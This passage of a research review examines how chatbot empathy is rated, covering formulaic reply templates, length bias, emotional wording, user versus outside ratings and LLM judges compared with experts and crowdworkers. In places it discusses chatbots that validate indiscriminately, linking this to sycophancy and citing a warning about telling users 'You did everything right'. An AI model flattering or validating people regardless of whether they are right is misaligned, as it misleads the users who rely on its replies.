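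Two replies can fit the template and have little wording in common, because each block allows several tactics in any order. The template also has no place for self-disclosure, offers of help or questions, and a personal story near the start is enough to stop a reply from fitting. The Reddit commenters wrote about themselves in 68% of their replies, while the models in the first study never did. Part of the difference in the second study therefore comes from personal stories, which chatbots can't tell honestly because they have no such experiences.

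The labels in the second study are also less reliable, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them. On the first study's replies, its average agreement with the human labels was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and only 0.45 for reappraisal. The broad result is still convincing, because the researchers built the template from the first study's replies and it also fitted most of the newer models' replies.

It is less clear that the template causes the high ratings. Raters may be responding to something else in the models' replies, such as fluency or how well the paraphrases capture the problem. About 40% of the human replies in the first study fitted the template. If raters preferred those to the other human replies, the template would be a more likely explanation, but Gueorguieva and colleagues do not report that comparison.

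### Why a good reply can be a poor habit

It makes sense to write a single reply this way because paraphrasing shows the person that the writer has understood the problem, and doing so before giving advice makes the advice more likely to suit them. Replies from people with psychology-related degrees fitted the template far more often than those from Reddit commenters, perhaps partly because their training taught them something similar. The researchers also could not rule out that a few of them had used a chatbot.

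The template's weakness appears over many replies. Suppose the nursing student writes again to say she has decided to tell her mother she passed. A reply that follows the template would begin by restating her plan and telling her that her feelings make sense. That was a good start the night before, but now she may need someone to question the plan. Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that using the same structure in every context implies some insensitivity to context. They also argue that it may help explain sycophancy, because a chatbot that always validates will also validate people who are wrong.

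Third-party ratings of single replies are unlikely to reveal that a model keeps doing the same thing across replies. Each rater in the first study saw between four and eight replies, from a mix of people and models, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. This problem differs from verbosity bias because raters can judge each reply correctly and their ratings can still be misleading about the chatbot.

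Gueorguieva and colleagues expect regular users to notice the pattern but did not test this. *MATE* (2025) provides some evidence for this from longer conversations. The researchers prompted a model to check its own replies for formulaic tone and indiscriminate empathy. Participants found the model more natural, but some complained that it encouraged them constantly. One called it "almost too inhumanly positive".

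### Cutting replies to half their length

The replies in these studies were mostly over 100 words. Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *EmPO*, found a clearer effect of length among much shorter replies. They trained a small chat model, Zephyr-7B, on conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and another responds. For each conversation, the training rewarded the original human response over one taken from a conversation about an opposite emotion. The human responses averaged 65 characters, and the trained model's averaged 63. The untrained baseline's averaged 152, or roughly two sentences.

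People with some education in psychology or social work rated the responses from 0 to 100 on four aspects of empathy. They strongly preferred the baseline. The researchers suspected this was partly because of its length, so they also tested a version that was asked for shorter messages and had its output capped. Its responses averaged 75 characters. The table shows how much higher raters scored the full baseline than the shortened one, in standard deviations.

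| Aspect of empathy | Advantage of the full-length baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of emotion | 0.39 | below 0.0001 |
| Appropriateness to the situation | 0.42 | below 0.001 |
| Naturalness | 0.30 | below 0.05 |
| Engagingness | 0.45 | below 0.0001 |

Sotolar and colleagues made 40 such comparisons between systems and warn that most are not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Under a standard correction, which would require a p-value below 0.00125, the differences in understanding, appropriateness and engagingness would remain significant, but the difference in naturalness would not.

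Length also accounts for much of the trained model's apparent weakness. The full baseline scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the trained model on understanding of emotion, but the shortened baseline scored only 0.04 higher.

Raters may not have been rewarding padding, since the shortened responses also used more common, less specific words and so probably lost some content. A 75-character response hardly has room to acknowledge a feeling and ask about it, so a second sentence may be useful. Sotolar and colleagues describe the preference for longer responses as a bias, but they also write that it "should not be disregarded".

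Raters preferred long responses, but short ones did better on one of the study's automated metrics. This metric compares a response's EPITOME scores with those of the original human response and counts a smaller difference as better. The human responses were short, so short responses had an advantage. Shortening the baseline improved its result from 1.06 to 0.79, and the trained model reached 0.70. Shortening alone therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement that training seemed to bring.

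### Experiments that change the emotional wording

None of the experiments below clearly makes a reply more emotional while keeping its length and content the same, so the evidence on intensity is mostly correlational.

Some experiments show only that people notice emotional wording. In *Designing Emotions for Health Care Chatbots*, 483 people in China looked at a screenshot of a chatbot discussing abdominal pain. Emotional wording raised the chatbot's perceived emotional intensity from 3.46 to 4.35, and emotional icons raised it from 3.62 to 4.15. The study did not measure whether participants felt the chatbot understood them.

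For *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o wrote 672 pieces of relationship advice. Half of the prompts told it to show that it understood the person's feelings, shared them and wanted to help. Third-party raters scored this advice higher than the rest, by 0.90 standard deviations for understanding feelings, 0.64 for sharing them and 0.29 for wanting to help. A separate group found it less human. The prompt asked for understanding as well as emotion, and could also have changed the length of the advice, so the result does not isolate the effect of emotional intensity.

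*Watching AI Think* (2026), which tested chatbots that display their "thinking" to the user, comes closer to separating the effect of emotional text from that of extra text. Participants rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness at 49.1 on average when the thinking was emotionally supportive, 39.2 when it displayed expertise, and 35.2 when no thinking was shown. Both kinds of thinking gave people more to read, but the emotional kind raised the score much more. This suggests that extra text alone did not cause the increase, although the two kinds also differed in content.

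*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of intensity. In it, 57 people chatted with versions of Gemini 2.0 that showed minimal, medium or maximal affective empathy, combined with the same three levels of cognitive empathy. Every version had a limit of eight sentences. The participants gave the ratings themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how ratings changed when each kind of empathy went from minimal to maximal.

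| Rating | More affective empathy | More cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot shared my feelings | +0.90 | no significant effect |
| The chatbot understood my perspective or intent | +0.46 | +0.31 |
| Its responses were useful | no significant effect | +0.87 |
| I trust it | no significant effect | +0.50 |

More emotional replies therefore made people feel better understood, apparently at least as much as replies meant to show more understanding did. They did not make the chatbot seem more useful or trustworthy, which is what one would expect if raters were giving credit for understanding that was not there. But the prompt included emotion recognition in affective empathy, so the more emotional replies may have been better at naming what people felt and deserved some of the credit.

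The increase in perceived understanding came almost entirely between the minimal and medium levels. At the maximal level, people noticed the additional emotion and rated shared feelings another 0.34 points higher, but they did not feel significantly better understood. This agrees with Lee's finding that asking GPT-4 for very high empathy hardly changed its ratings. Ratings of perceived understanding levelled off at the highest level, whereas they should have fallen if too much emotion is a burden, as Bennett-Weston and Howick's interviewees said.

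The eight-sentence limit also controls length only roughly, because sentences vary in length and the paper gives no word counts. About half of the 57 people were chatting about biology or American history, where there may have been little emotion to respond to.

Other results suggest that open emotion is not the main reason people rate models highly. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) compared relationship advice from people and models in two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants. The models' advice scored higher for understanding and motivation to help, but had no consistent advantage in emotional empathy. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), some users of an exercise-coaching chatbot rated the version without empathic wording as the most empathic.

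A better experiment would also vary the reply's emotional intensity relative to the user's message. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) offers a rubric for this. A reply gets 1 if it matches or slightly understates the user's emotion ("That sounds frustrating"), 2 if it uses a somewhat stronger word, 3 if it introduces outrage or catastrophe the user did not express, and 4 if it sounds more upset than the user. Researchers could write a version of the same reply for each level, keep the length and advice the same, and see whether ratings keep rising once the reply is more emotional than the user.

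## How people rate empathy in their own conversations

Third-party raters usually score chatbots' replies above those of doctors and other people. The person who receives a reply may judge it differently, partly because they usually know that a chatbot wrote it. In some studies, recipients rate chatbots' replies below people's. Other studies suggest that users barely notice differences in empathy that look obvious to an outsider.

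### Better conversations with less empathy

*The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 155 text conversations, 96 between a person and a chatbot and 59 between two people. The participants, crowdworkers paid to do small online tasks, read a news article, wrote a short essay about it, discussed it with their partner and then rated the partner. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with instructions to act like a highly empathetic person.

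| Participants' rating of their partner | Human partners | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Had genuine empathy (1–7) | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Felt the same emotions as me (0–4) | 2.37 | 1.62 |
| Could see my point of view (0–4) | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| Could identify with the situation in the article (0–4) | 2.70 | 2.04 |
| Closeness to me (1–6) | 4.23 | 4.28 |

The chatbots scored significantly lower than human partners on all four empathy questions, but users rated the conversations with chatbots as better overall. (Only the 102 conversations from the later of two datasets had a quality rating.) When a human partner showed little empathy, the conversation usually got a poor rating. Conversations with chatbots got good ratings even when users saw only low or moderate empathy, perhaps because users expected less empathy from a chatbot.

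Other crowdworkers rated the same conversations one turn at a time, without knowing that some involved chatbots. They gave the chatbots 2.74 out of 5 for empathy and the people 2.36, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). These third-party ratings correlated with the ratings from the other person in the conversation at 0.43 for human partners and −0.01 for chatbots, so they did not predict which chatbots users had found empathic.

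The chatbots were instructed to write no more than two sentences per turn and not to apologise too much, so they had little chance to benefit from verbosity bias. They still expressed more emotion than the people did, scoring 0.52 for emotional reactions against the people's 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 2, according to a model trained to predict EPITOME scores. Users rated partners with more emotional replies slightly higher, with correlations of 0.25 for people and 0.19 for chatbots, but they still rated the chatbots lower than the people overall.

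These conversations are a limited test of emotional support because participants were discussing somebody else's situation. One sample conversation is about the actor Billy Bob Thornton feeling that he wasn't good enough for Angelina Jolie. Some participants may have rated their partner's empathy for the people in the article rather than for themselves.

### Whether knowing that it is a chatbot explains the lower ratings

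The chatbots' messages began with "Bot:", and Liu and colleagues had no comparison group of people who didn't know they were talking to a chatbot. The main question also asked about "genuine empathy", so anyone who believes that chatbots have no feelings should give a low rating, however good the replies were. This belief seems to be common. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) described a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, though one pointed out that users can know this and still find it comforting.

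Some of the difference may have been in the replies themselves. GPT-4o, which was not told which partners were chatbots, also rated the chatbots lower than the people (4.10 compared with 4.98). It may have recognised the chatbots' style, although it identified them correctly only 61% of the time when the researchers asked it to. Another model, trained on EPITOME, detected far fewer interpretations of the partner's feelings in the chatbots' replies (0.07, compared with 0.31 for people), which could reflect a real lack of expressed understanding. However, GPT-4o's ratings of the chatbots hardly correlated with the users' ratings (0.06), so it may have rated them lower for different reasons.

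Experiments that vary the label separately from the author give clearer evidence. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people received a reply about a difficult situation in their own lives. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by people, but they felt less heard when they believed the reply came from AI. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the two kinds of reply did equally well when labeled correctly. Ruben's study of medical answers, described earlier, also found that both the real author and the label mattered.

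Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found a similar effect on closeness. Students exchanged answers to personal questions with a partner whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. On a nine-point scale, closeness averaged 4.17 when the partner was labelled human and 3.72 when the partner was labelled AI, regardless of whether a human or an AI had written the answers.

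When all the partners were labelled human and the questions were personal, students felt closer to the AI partners (4.48) than to the human ones (3.85). Both kinds of partner wrote about 300 words, so length probably doesn't explain the difference. The AI partners used a larger share of words about themselves, emotions and relationships, and students felt closer to partners who did this more. But the AI wrote its answers for invented characters, so their disclosures were fictional. No partner could respond to what the student had said, so better understanding doesn't explain the difference in closeness.

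Not every study finds a penalty for the AI label. In Festor and colleagues' experiments, third-party raters preferred AI-written relationship advice whatever the label said. But 288 participants (31%) failed a check on whether they remembered the task, and the researchers acknowledge that the label may have been too easy to miss.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI would reply to them, and labelled every reply truthfully. In three of the four experiments, people imagined themselves in a described situation. In the fourth, 148 people wrote about six situations of their own, and the researchers later sent them real replies to up to two of these. Participants chose human replies more often but rated the AI replies they received higher. In an experiment with 196 students,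 AI replies scored 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.18 in an experiment that used human replies selected for their quality.

People in these experiments rated AI replies only when they had chosen AI, so those ratings may come disproportionately from people who were open to it. But the label alone is unlikely to explain Liu's result, because the AI replies in Wenger's experiments did better despite their labels. Wenger's participants rated single replies, while Liu's had conversations meant to last at least 15 turns, with chatbots that could write only two sentences at a time. Liu's result may have arisen because a style that works well once becomes tiresome over 15 turns, or because the chatbots needed more room to show understanding.

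Wenger and colleagues also asked the 196 students how much effort the writer of each reply had made. The students rated the AI's effort 0.78 points higher than the human writers' on a five-point scale, even though they knew which replies came from AI. Replies that seemed to take more effort also got higher empathy ratings. If readers take length as a sign of effort, they seem to give credit for it even when they know an AI wrote the reply.

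### What users valued at work

In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate conversations about things they actually needed help with. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations with a chatbot. About 44% were requests for information or help with a task, 30% concerned personal issues and 26% problems at work. Each person used one of four chatbots: GPT-4, GPT-4 with a prompt asking for more empathy, Llama 2, or a version of GPT-3.5 that kept track of what the user wanted.

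After each conversation, users rated every reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) for empathy overall and on seven dimensions. They could mark a dimension as not applicable.

| Dimension | What the chatbot should do | A complaint from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Recognise my feelings | It gave seven productivity tips, then three more when the user said the list was overwhelming |
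| Cognitive understanding | Grasp my perspective and goals | It took four rounds of feedback to produce a detailed fitness plan |
| Response appropriateness | Respond suitably and know when to advise | It kept pushing one solution while the user described feelings about a boss |
| Prosocial expression | Show concern and a wish to help | It told a user who was distraught about suing a sister that it could not help |
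| Interest | Be curious and attentive | It listed five solutions to a conflict with a friend without exploring the problem |
| Contextual understanding | Consider my circumstances | It gave generic suggestions to a user who described feeling sad |
| Relational continuity | Remember and use what I said earlier | It wrote a five-paragraph email twice for a user who wanted a short blurb |

The length of chatbot replies had no significant effect on empathy ratings, for single replies or for whole conversations. Llama 2's replies averaged 1,827 characters and GPT-3.5's averaged 651, but their overall ratings did not differ significantly. People rated GPT-4 with the empathy prompt 0.35 to 0.47 points higher than the other three, after adjustment for other factors.

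This is better evidence against a general preference for length than most third-party studies provide, but it does not rule one out. In a subset of 672 conversations, about 90% had average scores that rounded to good or very good, which left little room for length to raise them. Some users may also have liked long replies while others disliked them, and these opposite effects would cancel out in the average.

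A single poor reply mattered much more. Conversations with at least one reply rated poor or very poor scored 0.66 points lower overall, after the same adjustment. The chatbot's replies averaged about the same length in conversations with and without a poor reply (1,359 and 1,372 characters), which suggests that the poor replies had a fault other than length.

Users ranked cognitive understanding as the most important dimension 54 times, response appropriateness 37 times and affective understanding 36 times. The last two counts are too close to show that responding appropriately matters more than recognising feelings. The users' comments suggest that emotional language was not enough for them, but a chatbot can recognise a feeling without using such language. One user wrote that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". Another had expected empathy to consist of lines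 such as "wow that sounds really hard, I am so sorry", but came to want a chatbot that knew when to ask questions, when to validate feelings and when to advise.

Users often complained about advice that came too early or that they had not asked for. They did not object to all advice, and one praised a reply that acknowledged their anxiety before suggesting what to do. Unwanted advice makes a reply longer, so a rater who gives credit for covering more points could reward the same advice that annoyed the user.

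The comments were optional, though, and came from technology workers who mostly liked AI. The importance rankings also reflect the many practical tasks in the study. Some users said affective understanding matters more in conversations about personal issues.

### When users do not notice the empathy

The coaching study *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* measured outcomes as well as ratings. Inactive people who wanted to exercise more talked to a GPT-4o coach on WhatsApp every two days for six weeks. The coach switched between three versions from week to week. One was instructed not to show empathy, and the standard version relied on GPT-4o's usual empathy. The most empathetic version looked for openings for empathy, such as "I could have done better", and responded to them in ways health professionals do.

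| Average score | Non-empathetic | Standard | Most empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How empathetic users found the coach | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow its advice (1–5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to follow it (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness of its advice (1–5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |

None of these differences was significant. Many users said in interviews that they had not noticed any change in empathy, and one "did not really care" about it in an exercise coach. An LLM judge using EPITOME, however, scored the non-empathetic version significantly lower on all three criteria, but did not clearly separate the other two versions.

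The evidence of benefit comes from changes over time in people's intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could. Both changed more favourably with the most empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one, by about 0.01 points per day (p = 0.031 for intention and 0.047 for confidence). Of the people who dropped out, half had their last conversation with the non-empathetic version and 17% with the most empathetic one. The researchers suggest that warmth can influence people who do not consciously notice it.

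That is possible, but the evidence is weak. Only 13 of the 33 people who started were in the main analysis, and the two positive results were barely significant among the many comparisons made. Those results also concern what people intended and felt able to do, while step counts rose during the study whichever version people used. The most empathetic version could also prolong a conversation by inviting people to say more, so any benefit might have come from the longer conversation. One user who did notice a difference described it as "more words, [showing] more caring". Another generally liked the empathetic version but found its reflective questions overwhelming when very stressed.

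The study still shows why ratings are a poor substitute for measuring benefit, since ratings alone cannot show whether the empathetic coach's benefit was real or due to chance. A developer who chose the version rated most useful would have picked the non-empathetic coach and missed the benefit, if it was real. Relying on the LLM judge would instead have led the developer to add extra empathy, which would have helped nobody if the benefit was due to chance.

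SENSE-7 found stronger links between empathy ratings and other signs of success. Users who gave higher empathy ratings also tended to feel that the task had succeeded (a correlation of 0.62) and to want to use the chatbot again (0.60). But users gave all these ratings just after the conversation, so a good mood or a useful answer from the chatbot could have raised them all. To find out whether empathy helps, researchers need to vary the chatbot's empathy and measure a later outcome. The coaching study tried to do this, but with far too few people.

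### Scoring the match between empathy wanted and given

Another approach is to score how well a reply's empathy fits what the user wants. In *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, Juan, Wang and Lee (2026) propose doing this by comparing "demand", how much empathy the user's message calls for, with "supply", how much the reply contains. Their method is based on signalling theory, the economic idea that a message is more credible when the sender has to give something up to send it.

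They measure both through three features. Emotional richness covers emotional vocabulary and elaboration. Perspective-taking means reasoning about someone's feelings or viewpoint. Contextual tailoring means specific detail, so a reply that mentions "your mom's surgery" scores higher than one that mentions "that situation". The score is then:

$$\text{Appropriateness} = 10 - |\text{Demand} - \alpha \times \text{Supply}|$$

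The factor α is below 1 because users tend to rate chatbots as less empathic than people even when the wording is comparable, a finding Juan and colleagues draw from Liu's work. They do not give α a value. The table uses an assumed value of 0.8 and assumed ranges of 0 to 10 for both demand and supply.

| | Supply 0 | Supply 5 | Supply 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Demand 4 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

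The best supply of empathy is demand divided by α. When demand is 4, the best supply is 5, and a reply with the maximum supply of 10 scores only 6, the same as a reply with no empathy. The formula can therefore penalise excess, which an ordinary empathy rating may not do. But when demand is 8, the best supply is 10, the top of the scale, so more empathy always scores better for the users who seem to need it most.

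This is a problem because supply still includes emotional vocabulary and elaboration, so a chatbot could raise its score with a distressed user by writing more and sounding more upset. The discount makes this worse. Without it, the best supply at a demand of 8 would be 8, and a supply of 10 would lose two points. Liu's chatbots already expressed more emotion than the people did, and users still found them less empathic. If users doubt that a chatbot can care, more emotional language may not reassure them. A single value for α is also hard to justify because the effect of an AI label varies so much between studies.

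A user's words can also be a poor guide to how much empathy they want. The nursing student in the earlier example wrote two short sentences with no emotional words, so her message would score low for emotional richness, although she may have been very upset. Some users in SENSE-7 rated replies lower for lacking things they had never asked for, such as videos. Suh and colleagues used a more direct measure, asking people before each conversation how much empathy they wanted. The answers did not significantly predict how empathic people later found the chatbot, but this result doesn't show whether people would have been happier with a chatbot that came closer to the amount they wanted.

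Juan and colleagues also do not explain how to combine the three features. If a rater adds them up, a reply with plenty of emotion and no detail could get the same total as a message with plenty of detail and little emotion. The 55-word reply to the student might then score well without mentioning her mother. Raters could avoid this by comparing each feature separately, or by judging whether the reply moves the user towards what they need, which is the idea behind EMPA.

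Juan and colleagues report no test of the formula, but they plan to try it on one of the two datasets that Liu used, where they expect to find that chatbots give too little contextual detail. Liu's version of that dataset has only 19 conversations with chatbots, and the instructions limited each turn to two sentences, so it would be a poor test of whether the formula detects replies that are too long or too emotional.

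## Experts, crowdworkers and language models rating the same conversations

In Bai's study, oncologists and patients disagreed about the same answers, and in Liu's, users and outside raters disagreed about the same chatbots. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of raters more systematically, using ratings of the same 200 conversations from communication experts, crowdworkers and LLMs. The LLMs' ratings were much closer to the experts' than the crowdworkers' were. This is the strongest case so far for using LLMs to rate empathy, but the study did not test whether length or emotional wording affects any of the raters.

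### Four frameworks and 21 questions

The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four datasets. In each conversation, one person describes a personal problem and another tries to support them. Each dataset has its own framework, meaning a set of questions and a rating scale.

| Framework | Scale | Median words per conversation | What raters judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 1–5 | 75 | Understanding of feelings, relevance, fluency |
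| EPITOME | 0–2 | 72 | Emotional reactions, interpretations, explorations |
| Perceived Empathy | 1–7 | 226 | Whether the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; emotional support, practical advice, effort |
| Lend an Ear | 1–5 | 385 | Validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding; unsolicited advice, focus on oneself, dismissing emotions |

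That makes 21 questions, which the paper calls sub-components. Perceived Empathy comes from Yin's study of whether AI can make people feel heard, but Kumar and colleagues used only the human-written replies. They created Lend an Ear, and its last three questions are about faults. In the Lend an Ear conversations, an LLM played the person with the problem, but people wrote all the supportive replies.

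Three of the paper's authors served as the experts: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The crowd ratings came from four different groups. Kumar and colleagues reused ratings that the original researchers had collected for three of the datasets, and recruited 150 new raters for Lend an Ear. They averaged the crowd's ratings of each conversation, except in EPITOME, where each conversation had only one rater. The LLMs were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models. The three models' ratings were similar, so the main results use Gemini's.

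### How weighted kappa measures agreement

Two raters who give nearly every reply a 4 will often agree by chance. Weighted kappa corrects for this, and it also treats a difference of three points as much worse than a difference of one. The version in this study squares the differences:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between the two raters}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

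A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. To find the difference expected by chance, one compares each score from one rater with every score from the other, including scores for different conversations.

Suppose an expert rates four conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a crowdworker rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average squared difference is 1, and the average expected by chance is 3.5, so kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. The two raters rank the conversations identically, but kappa is below 1 because the crowdworker rates each one a point higher. A low kappa can therefore mean that raters disagree about which replies are better, that one group gives higher scores throughout, or both.

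| Raters compared | Median kappa over 21 questions | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.58 | 0.11 to 0.84 |
| LLM with the experts' median rating | 0.60 | 0.17 to 0.86 |
| Crowd with the experts' median rating | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.70 |

(The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its table of results gives a median of 0.33.)

Kumar and colleagues set their threshold for high agreement at 0.58, which the LLM reached on 15 of the 21 questions and the crowd on one. The LLM also tended to do well only on the questions where the experts agreed with one another. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that LLM judges "are only as reliable as the framework is" (*Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?*, 2026).

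The researchers compared the LLM with the median of three experts' ratings, which smooths out individual oddities, but compared each expert with only one other person. The LLM's figure of 0.60 therefore does not show that it was better than an expert. The crowd had the same advantage as the LLM and still did much worse.

The LLM also had more help. Its prompt explained the researchers' view of good empathic communication and included three conversations with experts' scores. *Artificial Authority* describes a study of online counselling in which detailed guidelines raised the correlation between LLMs' and people's ratings by about 24% on average. However, EPITOME's crowdworkers had up to an hour of training and feedback on practice posts, and those who rated Lend an Ear saw examples of each behaviour.

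### Why crowdworkers gave higher ratings

The crowd's average rating was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. The LLM's ratings typically fell between the two. Kumar and colleagues call this "empathy inflation". They plot the ratings but do not state an average difference in points. They report that EPITOME's crowdworkers found a strong interpretation of the person's feelings in 50% of conversations, while the experts found one in 20%.

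Crowdworkers also gave credit for replies that the experts considered dismissive. In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts thought this treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed that it was dismissive, but three others counted it as validation, encouragement to say more or a demonstration of understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.

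Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers judge what a supporter seems to have meant, while experts judge what the supporter wrote. They also suggest that people who rarely write highly empathic messages may not recognise them, and that crowdworkers may put less effort into rating. They did not test any of these explanations, or test length or emotional wording as causes.

Crowdworkers gave higher ratings than the experts in all four frameworks, including the two with conversations of about 75 words, so the inflation also occurs in short conversations. Crowdworkers could still have favoured the longer replies within each set, but this would explain the gap only if length influenced them more than it influenced experts.

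Some of the inflation may come from different readings of a rubric. In one EPITOME conversation, a crowdworker found a strong interpretation in the words "I reconnected with an old friend", while the experts found only a weak one, in a different phrase. Kumar and colleagues object that the crowdworker's phrase does not directly communicate anything about feelings. But under the original rubric by Sharma and colleagues, a supporter can show strong understanding by describing a similar experience of their own, and the crowdworker may have applied that rule. In the same conversation, the crowdworker rated "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" a strong exploration and the experts rated it a weak one. Here the experts seem to have been right, because the rubric reserves the top score for questions that name a specific feeling or experience.

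The inflation also makes the crowd's kappa hard to interpret. If the crowd's ratings had the same spread as the experts' but averaged one standard deviation higher, a kappa of 0.33 would correspond to a correlation of 0.5. The crowd might then be fairly good at picking the better of two replies, which is what matters for comparing chatbots, even though its scores were too high.

### When the person who received the reply disagrees with the experts

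For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies. Their answers seem the natural standard, because these questions ask whether a reply would make them feel, for example, understood or validated. The experts predicted those answers poorly, with a median kappa of 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowdworkers.

Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may agree only because both rate generously. Recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and kappa is higher when two groups use the same part of the scale. The paper reports only kappa, not a correlation, which would show whether the experts ranked the replies in the same order as the recipients. It also does not report how closely the LLM's ratings matched the recipients'. The LLM's kappa of 0.53 with the experts on "understood" is therefore good evidence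 that it can reproduce expert judgement, but much weaker evidence that it can identify who felt understood.

### Questions that raters answer reliably

Raters agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less about whether the supporter had shown understanding.

| Question | Expert with expert (median) | LLM with experts | Crowd with experts |
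|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Effort (Perceived Empathy) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Understanding of feelings (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
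| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Length and emotional wording are more likely to be mistaken for understanding than for any other part of empathy. If three experts cannot agree on whether a reply shows understanding, their ratings are a poor standard for deciding whether a longer reply deserved its higher score.

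The problem may be partly how the frameworks define understanding. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) also compared an LLM's ratings with people's, and of four kinds of empathy, agreement was highest for interpretation (0.75, on a measure similar to weighted kappa). The human raters were psychology students trained on the study's own coding scheme. Training can make raters apply a definition consistently even if the definition is wrong.

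Crowdworkers did best on emotional reactions, the EPITOME question about warmth, compassion and concern. They agreed with the experts more than the LLM did, so they can recognise emotional language. If such language misleads them, it may do so by raising their ratings on other questions, such as whether the supporter understood the problem.

The LLM did worst at recognising when a supporter dismissed someone's emotions. None of the three models exceeded 0.17 on this question with any prompt the researchers tried. An LLM judge with this weakness could give a good score to a reply that sounds kind but dismisses the person's emotions.

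### Rating how much effort the writer made

One Perceived Empathy item is "Rate how much effort the responder put into writing the response." Raters had to infer effort from the text, and length is the easiest evidence to use. Relying on length biases the ratings if researchers use this item to compare people with chatbots, though not necessarily if people wrote all the replies.

The experts agreed well with each other about effort (0.66), and the LLM agreed with them slightly better (0.70). This is surprising, since Kumar and colleagues say that raters disagree more when they must guess at a writer's intentions. Perhaps the raters all relied on something visible, such as length or detail. The paper does not report how effort ratings varied with word count, so this is only a guess.

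Wenger and colleagues found a strong link between perceived effort and empathy. Among their 196 students, each additional point for effort was associated with 0.80 more points for empathy, although the students might have inferred effort from how caring the reply was.

The nine Perceived Empathy questions overlap heavily as well. For eight of them, an expert's answers to the other questions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the answer. Raters may have formed one overall impression of a reply and used it to answer nearly every question, so anything that improved that impression, including length, could raise most scores together. The overlap also means the study's 21 questions provide far fewer than 21 independent tests of the LLM.

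### Biases that experts and LLMs could share

An LLM judge that scored replies at random, or mainly by length when the experts did not, could hardly have reached 0.60 agreement with the experts. But a bias that both share does not lower their agreement. If an expert and an LLM each add one point to every long reply and otherwise agree, their kappa is 1. Saito's measure of verbosity bias has the same limitation.

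The partly trained raters in the study by Sotolar and colleagues still preferred longer responses, so expertise may not protect raters from this bias.

The LLM could also have learned a preference for length from its prompt. The prompt contains seven examples of a weak reply followed by a more empathic alternative, and in all seven the alternative is longer. In one, the supporter's reply to a person who feels detached is eight words long: "Do you feel like you're going through depression?" The 25-word alternative first acknowledges that the person feels numb and then asks an open question. The extra words are useful, and an LLM could learn to reward what they add, but it could also learn that longer replies deserve higher scores.

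None of the 21 questions covers whether a reply is too emotional. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, Groh warns that chatbots can validate too much, for example by telling someone "You did everything right". A judge using these frameworks could match the experts perfectly without penalising this. Lend an Ear deducts points for unsolicited advice, which is a common way of making a reply longer, but not for extra sympathy.

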